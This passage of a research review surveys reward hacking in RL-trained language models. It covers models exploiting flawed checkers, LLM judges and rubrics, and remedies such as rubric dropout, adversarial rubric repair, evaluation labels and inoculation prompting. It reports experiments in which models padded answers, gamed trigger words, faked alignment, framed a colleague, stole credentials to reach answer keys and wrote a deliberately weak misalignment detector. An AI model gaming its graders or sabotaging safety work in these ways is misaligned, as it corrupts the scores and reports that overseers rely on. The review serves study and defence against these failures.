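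*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted errors like this in a checker for arithmetic problems. With a clean checker, the trained model got 85.6% of the problems right. When the checker also accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When it accepted answers that began with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a third error that worked only half the time. Neither the overall error rate nor $J$ predicted these outcomes. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage depended on how often the model initially produced the trigger, multiplied by the advantage the trigger gave.

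These errors were artificial, but models have also learned to exploit similar ones in real judges. In one experiment in the review, 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted as a correct answer. Whether a model learns to exploit such an error can depend on chance. In another experiment, five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

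A model can also work around false negatives. When a checker rejected answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

Some systematic errors do little harm because the model can't exploit them. One set of programming tests passed enough wrong programs to inflate the training reward by 8.4 points, but the model's accuracy on new problems hardly changed.

Rule-based programs that compare answers tend to reject correct ones, while language models used as judges tend to accept wrong ones. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The judge is therefore riskier for training if training can lead the model to the wrong answers that the judge accepts.

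### Weak and strong judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied judge errors that nobody had planted. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, each with a rubric from RubricHub. For each field, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same.

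A reference panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which had no influence on training, applied the same rubrics to the same answers. So when the training judge's scores rose faster than the panel's, the difference had to come from the judging.

To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at 300 test questions every 25 training steps. They found the criteria that the training judge accepted now but had rejected 25 steps earlier, and calculated what share of them all three panel members rejected:

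$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly accepted criteria that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all newly accepted criteria}}$$

Suppose an answer newly satisfies the judge on criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and the whole panel rejects the last two. The exploitation rate is (3 + 2)/10, or 50%.

| Training judge | Field | Agreement with panel before training | Verdicts that were too generous | Exploitation rate during training |
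|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

At the start of the medical run with the weak judge, a tenth of the judge's verdicts were too generous. By the end, about two thirds of the model's newly credited answers were wrong. The share of overly generous verdicts rose by about 25 points for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters too, so larger models were no safer.

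The rise could have happened without the model exploiting the judge more and more. As real improvements run out, the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits even if their number stays the same. However, the HealthBench scores are some evidence that the answers did get worse. The untrained model scored 21.4%. Training with the weak judge raised this to 29.3% by step 200, but the score fell to 27.7% by step 450. (The paper describes this as losing 25% of the gain, but its scores give about a fifth.) With the strong judge, the model finished at 31.6%. Training with the weak judge was therefore still better than no training, but more than half of that training was wasted.

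The panel isn't perfect either. Mahmoud and colleagues found that its members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the strong training judge did, so some of the 15–21% may be the panel's errors.

GPT-5.4 described why the training judge had gone wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and another model sorted the descriptions. There were three main kinds of error, shown here with invented examples:

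- **Accepting part of a criterion (36.0%).** The criterion requires a side effect and its treatment, but the answer gives only the side effect.
- **Accepting something the answer never states (34.6%).** The criterion requires a warning not to stop the medicine suddenly, but the answer only says to take it every day.
- **Matching too loosely (29.4%).** The criterion requires a fact about type 1 diabetes, but the answer discusses diabetes in general.

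The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones should help with the first kind whichever judge a developer uses.

### When the rubric is the problem

A good judge can still apply a bad rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and asked the panel to compare its answers with the original model's. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%.

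They also rated the answers without a rubric on a scale from 1 to 7, both for questions with RubricHub rubrics and for HealthBench questions:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
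| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a symptom or a disclaimer, while only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could be false or long-winded. The model responded with longer answers, which grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778 and contained more false claims.

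HealthBench's physician-written rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults. The overall decline on HealthBench was much smaller, and the judges without a rubric preferred the original on only 57% of questions, excluding ties. These results fit the explanation, but the questions also differed, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the explanation by retraining the model with more balanced rubrics.

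The judges without a rubric weren't neutral, though, because they were instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That standard is sensible, but it builds in some of the preference that the experiment found. No people compared the answers, and language models can share biases, such as the preference for AI-written text that Meta found. Training with a stronger judge did reduce the problem. In science, the overall rating fell by 0.31 with the strong judge and by 1.65 with the weak one.

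### Has the model absorbed the rubric?

Running three expensive judges throughout training isn't always practical, so Mahmoud and colleagues developed a test that uses only the model in training. They put the rubric in the model's prompt and had it write ten answers to each question. They then calculated how probable the model found those answers with and without the rubric. If $C$ is the rubric and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in answer $y$, the gap is the average of:

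$$\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, C)}{|y|}$$

A gap near zero means the model would write much the same answers without seeing the rubric, so it has learned what the rubric requires. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, a gap of −0.3. If training raises the log-probability without the rubric to −0.7, the gap shrinks to −0.1.

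Answers written with the rubric visible make a good target because they score well even before any training. The untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the medical rubrics, while no version trained with the weak judge scored above 0.38 without seeing them.

In all four main runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's scores (correlations between 0.91 and 0.97). With the weak judges, the gap was closest to zero partway through training, then stopped improving or got worse even as the training judge's scores kept rising. A developer could stop training when the gap stops improving.

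Early stopping helped little in these runs. Across three sizes of model, the last version scored between 0.45% and 1.81% below the best panel score, while the version with the smallest gap scored at most 0.13% below it. The test also can't detect a bad rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, yet judges without the rubric ranked the final medical model below the original.

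### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, several biases act at once and nobody knows the true quality of an answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by adding one known bias to the reward. One judge scored each answer normally, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature. The first judge's score served as the measure of quality.

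They trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, HealthBench and the instruction-following test VerInstruct. The four planted features were specific words, phrases that bless the user, praise for the model's own answer, and a rigid format. The table shows the training step at which the model began to exploit each one. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in good answers.

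| Dataset | Planted bias | Exploitation began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Specific words | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Blessings | Never | – |
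| HealthBench | Format | Never | – |

Models generally exploited features sooner if those features often appeared in good answers, perhaps because training made both more common. Six cases are too few to be sure, but they suggest that a short trial run can miss a bias, since self-praise took more than 450 steps to appear. The two biases that never appeared might have done so with more training.

The format bias also spread more slowly once the model had found it. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model to use each feature, it succeeded 66% of the time with the format and at least 95% of the time with each of the others.

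Exploiting the bias made the models worse at their tasks. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. But on ArenaHard, the VerInstruct model trained with the self-praise bias scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without a planted bias. ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge, and that judge may give higher scores for some of the same tricks.

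Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that looks for exploitation in training logs but doesn't fix it. The agent can see the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not which part of a score is the bonus. The best version compared answers from early and late in training and detected exploitation in all six runs. Its estimates of when the exploitation began were off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six.

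### Better judges

The most obvious remedy is to replace a weak judge with a strong one, and Mahmoud and colleagues greatly reduced exploitation this way. Gupta and Joshi, however, describe a checker that was far more accurate than the usual one but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. In another experiment, a model trained with judges that reasoned before scoring learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge meant to catch such tricks. Its answers won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing test.

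Developers can also train a judge to resist known tricks. This training cut one judge's average false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse that false positives had caused. A new search still found words that made the improved judge accept 9% to 31% of wrong answers.

Using a stronger judge is also expensive. In the Rubric Dropout experiments, the stronger judge cost at least 20 times as much as the one used for training.

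### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the cheap judge and makes the rubric less predictable. At each training step, the software ignores a new random 30% or 50% of the criteria and calculates the score from the rest. It scores all the answers in a GRPO group on the same criteria so that they can be compared fairly.

Suppose two answers each score 1 point above their group's average before the total is divided by the weights. The first answer's lead comes from one criterion worth 1 point, and the second's from ten criteria worth 0.1 each. If half the criteria are randomly dropped at each step, both answers lead by 0.5 on average, but the first answer's lead is always either 1 or 0, while the second's usually stays close to 0.5. Dropout therefore makes the reward less reliable for answers that depend on one trick, such as opening with a tidy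 summary to satisfy "well organised". Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and haven't established that it explains their results.

In one study, researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them on separate benchmarks. Without dropout, the medical model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the same rise and fall for models trained against reward models in their 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

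| 8-billion-parameter model | Peak score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, no dropout | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, no dropout | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Over 600 steps, the science model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. Stopping at the peak without dropout would have given 67.5%, ten points better than the later average with dropout. Early stopping therefore helped more than dropout here, and much more than it did in the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues. Finding the peak requires a trustworthy judge, but that judge only has to grade occasional samples.

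If two criteria are nearly the same, the trick raises the score just as much when only one is dropped. A version that drops similar criteria together did better for both subjects and every model size. Dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, presumably because too little of the rubric was left. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished between answers also did worse, with a late medical score of 27.0%.

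### Repairing rubrics before training

Dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric never had. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for missing criteria before training starts. Their method, RubricArmor, has one AI agent attack a rubric and another repair it:

1. The attacker writes a bad answer that should satisfy every criterion.
2. A judge checks that the answer gets full marks, and another model confirms that it has a serious fault.
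3. The repairer revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks.
4. A reviewer checks that the revision catches the fault and keeps the valid criteria.

The process repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks until the repairer adds a criterion about the location.

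The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best existing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote without any refinement. The improvement didn't come from longer rubrics, which grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on average in one group of tests. Accuracy was lower, at 71.7%, when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out the bad answers.

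The checklist experiments showed that a rubric's accuracy at choosing between answers is a poor guide to how well it works in training, so the RL results matter more. RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 cases across three models and five measures, often by a small margin. It led on every measure that corrects for length and formatting, which suggests that the models weren't just padding their answers. But the experiments don't compare the training score with a more trustworthy one as training continues, so they are only indirect evidence that the method reduces exploitation.

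### Updating rubrics during training

An attacker may not think of every trick that a model will find. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead revises the rubrics in response to what the model writes. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a reference answer to each prompt with access to the rubric. During training, a judge compares the model's highest-scoring answer with that reference. If the model has exploited a criterion, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a new rule against the trick. An answer that breaks one of these new rules scores zero. If the judge finds no exploitation, it turns the most important difference in quality between the two answers into a sharper criterion.

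One user asked for a sports broadcast script. The rubric required "a script", and the model returned Python code. The reference answer was a broadcast script, so the judge could identify the mistake and added a rule that excludes programming scripts.

The reference answers were essential. People agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about exploitation when it had them, compared with 67.1% when it didn't. On the instruction-following test InfoBench, the full method scored 83.9%, compared with 81.2% from leaving the rubrics alone. A version that only repaired exploited criteria, without references, scored 77.4%. Averaging the new rules into the score was less effective than the zero penalty, because a model could make up for breaking them by earning points elsewhere.

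With fixed rubrics, the model's win rate against the reference answers peaked around step 100 and then declined, while with CARE it was still rising at step 300, when it reached 47%. This measure may overstate CARE's benefit because GPT-4.1 wrote the reference answers for both training and testing. Although the test prompts were new, CARE had refined its rubrics by comparison with the same model it was later measured against. Three hundred steps is also fairly short, given that self-praise took more than 450 steps to appear in the planted-bias experiments.

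The method needs a reliable reference answer to every prompt, and such answers may not exist for tasks that no current model can do well. A developer who has them could also use them for SFT, but that worked less well here. SFT scored 82.2% on InfoBench and 1.3% on ArenaHard-2.0, where CARE scored 10.7%.

### How often frontier models cheat

The remedies above come from experiments on small open models. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study of frontier models acting as agents, in which scripts graded how the agents used software tools. The 13 models exploited flaws in the grading at rates from 0% to 22.3%. Making the scripts harder to exploit cut the rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents still completed as many tasks.

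These rates measure cheating in tests, but they don't show how much of it comes from errors in the models' training scores. The cause matters because a model that learns to exploit its scores may also start to misbehave in other ways. A low rate also doesn't prove that the scores were sound. The medical model that padded its answers did what its rubrics rewarded, and a test for cheating might not count that.

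## Should the model be told how it will be scored?

In most of the training described so far, the judge sees the rubric but the model sees only the request, so the model has to infer from its scores what the rubric rewards. A developer could instead add an evaluation label (text that describes how the output will be scored) to the input.

Take the earlier example of users whose rubrics reward either brief or detailed summaries. If each input also includes "The grader prefers brevity" or "The grader prefers detail", the model can learn to satisfy both rubrics. It now trains on an input $x$, a label $\ell$ and the scoring function $s$ that the label describes, and the objective becomes:

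$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\ell,s)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,\, \ell)}\,[\,s(y)\,]$$

After training, the developer can write any label, including one for a scoring function that nobody could build, such as a grader who never makes a mistake.

Evaluation labels describe a standard, whereas the score markers used in SFT record how well one stored answer scored. Deliberative alignment is nearly the opposite of labelling, because it removes the written policy from the input so that the model learns to recall the policy.

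### What a label could teach

Suppose a grader overrates long answers. If the model isn't told this, nothing in its training separates the grader's mistake from what users want, and it will pad its answers for everyone. With a label such as "This grader overrates long answers", the model could learn to pad only for that grader and stop when the label changes.

But the same label also reveals the flaw in the grader, so a model that might have needed thousands of samples to find it can exploit it immediately. Labels could also teach a more general habit of checking how the grader works and doing whatever scores highest. Such a model would behave well only under a strict grader.

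Hiding the scoring details may not prevent exploitation, because a capable model could work out most of them from its scores and from what it has read about AI training. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked another company, seemingly to learn how their own scorer worked, though it doesn't show that training on scores was the cause. Secrecy might still delay exploitation, but developers can't rely on it as models improve.

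### Training on biased news articles

*Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training* proposes Evaluation Conditioned Training (ECT), in which every training example has a label that accurately describes its flawed evaluator. When people use the model, the developer replaces this label with a description of a better evaluator. The proposal assumes that describing flawed feedback is easier than fixing it, and that the model has already learned enough to predict what a better evaluator would favor.

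The researchers tested ECT on news writing. They generated about 1,900 short articles, each with a strong or moderate slant to the left or right, and used them to fine-tune three copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. Every prompt nonetheless asked for an unbiased article.

| Model | Label in training | Label in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | None | None |
| Shuffled labels | A random slant | "Unbiased" |
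| ECT | The article's actual slant | "Unbiased" |

No model had seen the "unbiased" label in training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the new articles for bias from 0 to 10. The ECT model's average score was 53.9% lower than the ordinary SFT model's and 41.8% lower than the shuffled-label model's. Claude failed 27% of the ordinary model's articles for lack of objectivity, 23% of the shuffled-label model's and none of the ECT model's.

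The two percentages imply that the shuffled model was about 21% less biased than the ordinary one. So the word "unbiased" helped a little even when training had taught the model to ignore labels, but most of the improvement came from matching labels to articles. The ECT model beat the shuffled one on only 60.5% of topics, so much of its advantage probably came from avoiding the most slanted articles.

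The untrained Llama model was already good at this task, with an average bias of 2.25 and a 97.5% pass rate on the objectivity test. ECT may only have restored an ability that training on biased articles had damaged, as a commenter on the post objected. The researchers accepted this description but defended the design. They wanted to imitate a developer who has only biased data, and any experiment that can measure success has to withhold better data that the researchers have.

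The "unbiased" label also lies between left and right, both of which the model had seen. This makes it an easier test than asking for a standard beyond anything in the training data, although the amount of bias was lower than in any training example.

### A larger test of political balance

Harris, Corra and colleagues (*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, 2026) repeated the experiment with a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and five training runs per method. This time, the model answered pairs of questions from opposing political viewpoints, and a judge decided whether it had treated both sides equally well.

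| Model | Pairs answered even-handedly |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 82.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 49.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| ECT | 64.8% |

Biased training lowered the score by 32.2 points, and ECT recovered 15 of them. Shuffled labels gave no benefit here, so the wording of the test label can't explain the gain. But the judge and the model that wrote the biased answers were both versions of Claude, and Harris and colleagues warn that the judge may favour writing like its own.

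ECT would be more useful if it also beat the untrained model, or a model trained only on the least biased examples, but neither experiment shows that it does.

### Labels for a suggestible grader

The second ECT experiment used RL. A user gives an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model has to say whether it is correct. The reward depends on the grader's suggestibility $s$, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training:

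| User's answer | Model says "incorrect" | Model says "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1 | $s$ |
| Right | 0 | The larger of 1 and $s$ |

When the user is wrong, honesty earns more than agreeing if $s$ is below 1, and less if $s$ is above 1. The label converts $s$ to a percentage, so training covered suggestibility levels from 33% to 100%. In the test, the label was always 0%.

Without a useful label, this reward barely favours honesty. If the values of $s$ are evenly spread, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 on average, the same as correcting it. A model that can read the label can correct the answer when $s$ is below 1 and agree when it is above 1, which raises the average to 1.125.

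Harris and colleagues trained nine models with each method, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Model | Sycophantic errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| RL without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| RL with shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| ECT | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The error rates seem to be percentages of all responses, since error and accuracy add up to about 100%. If half the users' answers were wrong, as in the original experiment's training data, then the untrained model accepted nearly all of the wrong ones.

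The ECT result is an average over nine models, of which six learned to use the label and three remained sycophantic. The original post also describes a lot of tuning. The researchers wrote suggestibility as a percentage, put the label in bold, adjusted the learning rate and other settings, and added a large bonus for varied outputs to stop the model from settling on a strategy that ignored the label. The news experiment needed little of this. ECT may have needed more because the difference between 1 and 1.125 is small, which gives the model little incentive to read the label. The post itself suggests that SFT gives a more informative training signal than RL and that its labels used words in more familiar ways.

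This experiment is also a weak test of whether a model can meet a standard higher than any in its training. Training examples labeled 33% to 67% already rewarded honesty, so a developer could have trained on those alone. In the original experiment, sycophancy even rose slightly as the label approached 0%.

### Will the model believe the label?

A label may be wrong in ways that the developer doesn't notice. If it reads "This grader checks every fact" but the grader checks only names and dates, the model could learn that checking every fact means checking names and dates. If the developer later used that label to describe a better grader, the model would then misinterpret it. The ECT post accepts this possibility but argues that feedback is still easier to describe than to perfect, and that the method only has to improve alignment, not solve it.

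A capable model may also disbelieve the label. If the label describes a perfect grader, the model may act as if it will be scored by one of the imperfect graders it met in training. The post calls this "rolling to disbelieve". The researchers argue that a label will still influence a model that is unsure how it is being evaluated, but they remain uncertain. Their experiments provide little evidence about this risk, because the models were small and an unbiased editor is plausible.

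The commenter who objected to the news experiment also worried that ECT could make a model better at exploiting weak graders. In the sycophancy experiment, the model did become more sycophantic when the label described a more suggestible grader. It wasn't clearly worse than the other models, which were sycophantic under every label, but its honesty now depended on the label, which gives whoever writes the label a lot of control over the model.

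### When cheating changes other behaviour

Labels matter more if learning to exploit a scoring function makes a model misbehave elsewhere. Researchers first found this kind of spread, called emergent misalignment, in models that praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice after being fine-tuned to write insecure code.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that reward hacking can have a similar effect. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and trained it with RL in real programming environments. As expected, it learned to cheat. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to be aligned, without being trained to do so. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it wrote a deliberately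 weak tool for detecting misalignment.

Training with human feedback only partly fixed the problem. The model then seemed aligned in ordinary conversation but not when programming, so a test based on chat would have missed much of the misalignment.

A later Anthropic experiment used a much larger set of flawed tasks. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments that they knew it could cheat in. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It never made such attacks before this training. Yet the trained model appeared aligned when there was no obvious grader or when misbehaviour wouldn't have earned a higher score. The experiment didn't involve evaluation labels, but it shows that information about a grader could bring out the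 worst behaviour in a model that has learned to seek rewards.

### Giving permission to cheat

In the November 2025 study, Anthropic also tried some training prompts that strictly forbade reward hacking and others that allowed or encouraged it. The prompts that forbade it led to far more misalignment in other situations, and the ones that encouraged it led to much less.

The proposed explanation is that the prompt changes what cheating implies about the model. A model that cheats after being told not to is learning to disobey. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe the harmful step as going from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". If the prompt permits cheating, the model can learn to cheat without taking that step.

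Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, define it as changing the training prompts to request an undesired behaviour so that the model doesn't learn to do it without being asked. For example, they add an instruction to hard-code a solution that passes the tests, then remove it after training. In four experiments with SFT, this reduced the undesired behaviour without much loss of the skills the data was meant to teach.

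They also found that a prompt works better if it strongly produces the behaviour before training. The SFT loss may explain this. If the model gives a short hack a probability of 1%, the loss on that hack is $-\log 0.01$, or 4.6, and training will change the model a lot. If the added instruction raises the probability to 90%, the loss is only 0.1, so there is little left to learn.

An inoculation prompt is similar to an evaluation label because it accurately tells the model that cheating will score well. But inoculation requires the developer to predict the bad behaviour and request it by name, whereas an ECT label only has to describe the evaluator, so in theory ECT could cover exploits that nobody predicted. Harris and colleagues leave a direct comparison of the two methods to future work.

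### Replications with open models

Researchers outside Anthropic have only partly reproduced its result. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming tasks with three known exploits. The models learned to cheat consistently, but other misbehaviour varied widely. One of the most misaligned models had an overall misbehaviour rate of 12.8%, most of it from a single test in which, 65% of the time, it framed a colleague for breaking the rules. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also found cheating without severe misalignment.

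Inoculation had no clear benefit in the UK experiments, which tried six prompts. On two of the tests, misbehaviour was most frequent with inoculation prompts. But each prompt was run only once, on the smallest model, with a KL penalty that later runs suggested may reduce emergent misalignment. There may have been too little misalignment for inoculation to prevent.

Jose and Stastny (2026) did reproduce the benefit in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so cheating was an easy way to pass. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned. When the prompt included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

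Jose and Stastny then tried giving the same information before RL instead of in the prompt. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards, the model described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged in a debate. Yet after RL, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that cheated but had not seen the documents.

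The documents did influence later training when they created a new association. A model that had read that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suspect that the link between cheating and bad character was already too strong for the documents to break. They tested only one model and one set of tasks. Even so, developers shouldn't assume that a model that can state and defend a principle will generalise from it.

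### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time with an inoculation prompt and almost never without it. But the prompt explained exactly how to override the program that checked the answers, so removing it took away the instructions for cheating as well as the permission.

Certain prompts can also still bring the behaviour out. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The models behaved well by default, but the prompt "You are evil" brought the misalignment back, and "You write secure code" did so to some extent.

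Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that harmless prompts can do the same. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that normally causes it to adopt Adolf Hitler's persona when given a certain formatting instruction. With that instruction, models trained without inoculation identified as Hitler 31% of the time. The inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" suppressed the persona in nine of ten models, but when the researchers put that prompt back, those nine identified as Hitler almost every time. Some also did so after "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

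*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers the explanation that prompts bring the behaviour back when the model represents them internally in a similar way to the inoculation prompt, so two prompts with opposite meanings can have the same effect.

These experiments used SFT, mostly on answers that the model hadn't written. RL uses the model's own outputs, which may reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that requested wrong answers. When the model had written the answers itself, the original prompt later produced misaligned responses 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. Harmless and opposite prompts no longer produced any misaligned responses. Training on self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including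 reasoning in the training data reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

ECT could have a similar weakness. A model trained to write slanted articles under one label and balanced ones under another might write slanted articles for any user whose request resembles the first label.

### Labels that users can't type

Several methods try to keep the benefit of inoculation without leaving a trigger that anyone can use. *Stratified inoculation*, from *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), adds clean examples with ordinary prompts to teach the model not to behave badly under those prompts. In three experiments with harmful advice, this caused less emergent misalignment than plain inoculation, but prompts structured like the inoculation prompt still tended to cause the most leakage. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with a small set of extra weights that the developer can remove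 after training.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, use an invented token instead. They train the token to represent the bad behaviour, using about 1,000 pairs of answers with and without that behaviour, while the rest of the model stays fixed. The token then serves as the inoculation prompt during fine-tuning. The developer deletes the token before releasing the model, so no text a user types can produce it.

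On a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports, a Qwen model given the English inoculation prompt was misaligned 32% of the time after stratified inoculation and 0.1% of the time after the new method. The method also worked on a dataset of reward hacks, but it failed to contain sycophancy and harassment.

The bad behaviour remains in the weights. Africa and Holmes gave a simulated attacker access to those weights and used an automated search to find prompts that would bring the behaviour back. The search failed on Qwen, partly succeeded on OLMo and largely succeeded on Gemma. A different approach, gradient routing, directs what the model learns from flagged examples into separate weights and then deletes those weights. It usually left less of the bad behaviour, but on Qwen and Gemma it also lost more of the useful behaviour in the same examples.

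Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. It is probably best used as a backup, since Africa and Holmes cite evidence that it only partially protects against reward hacking in RL. Even when inoculation prompting works as intended, the scoring function still rewards cheating.
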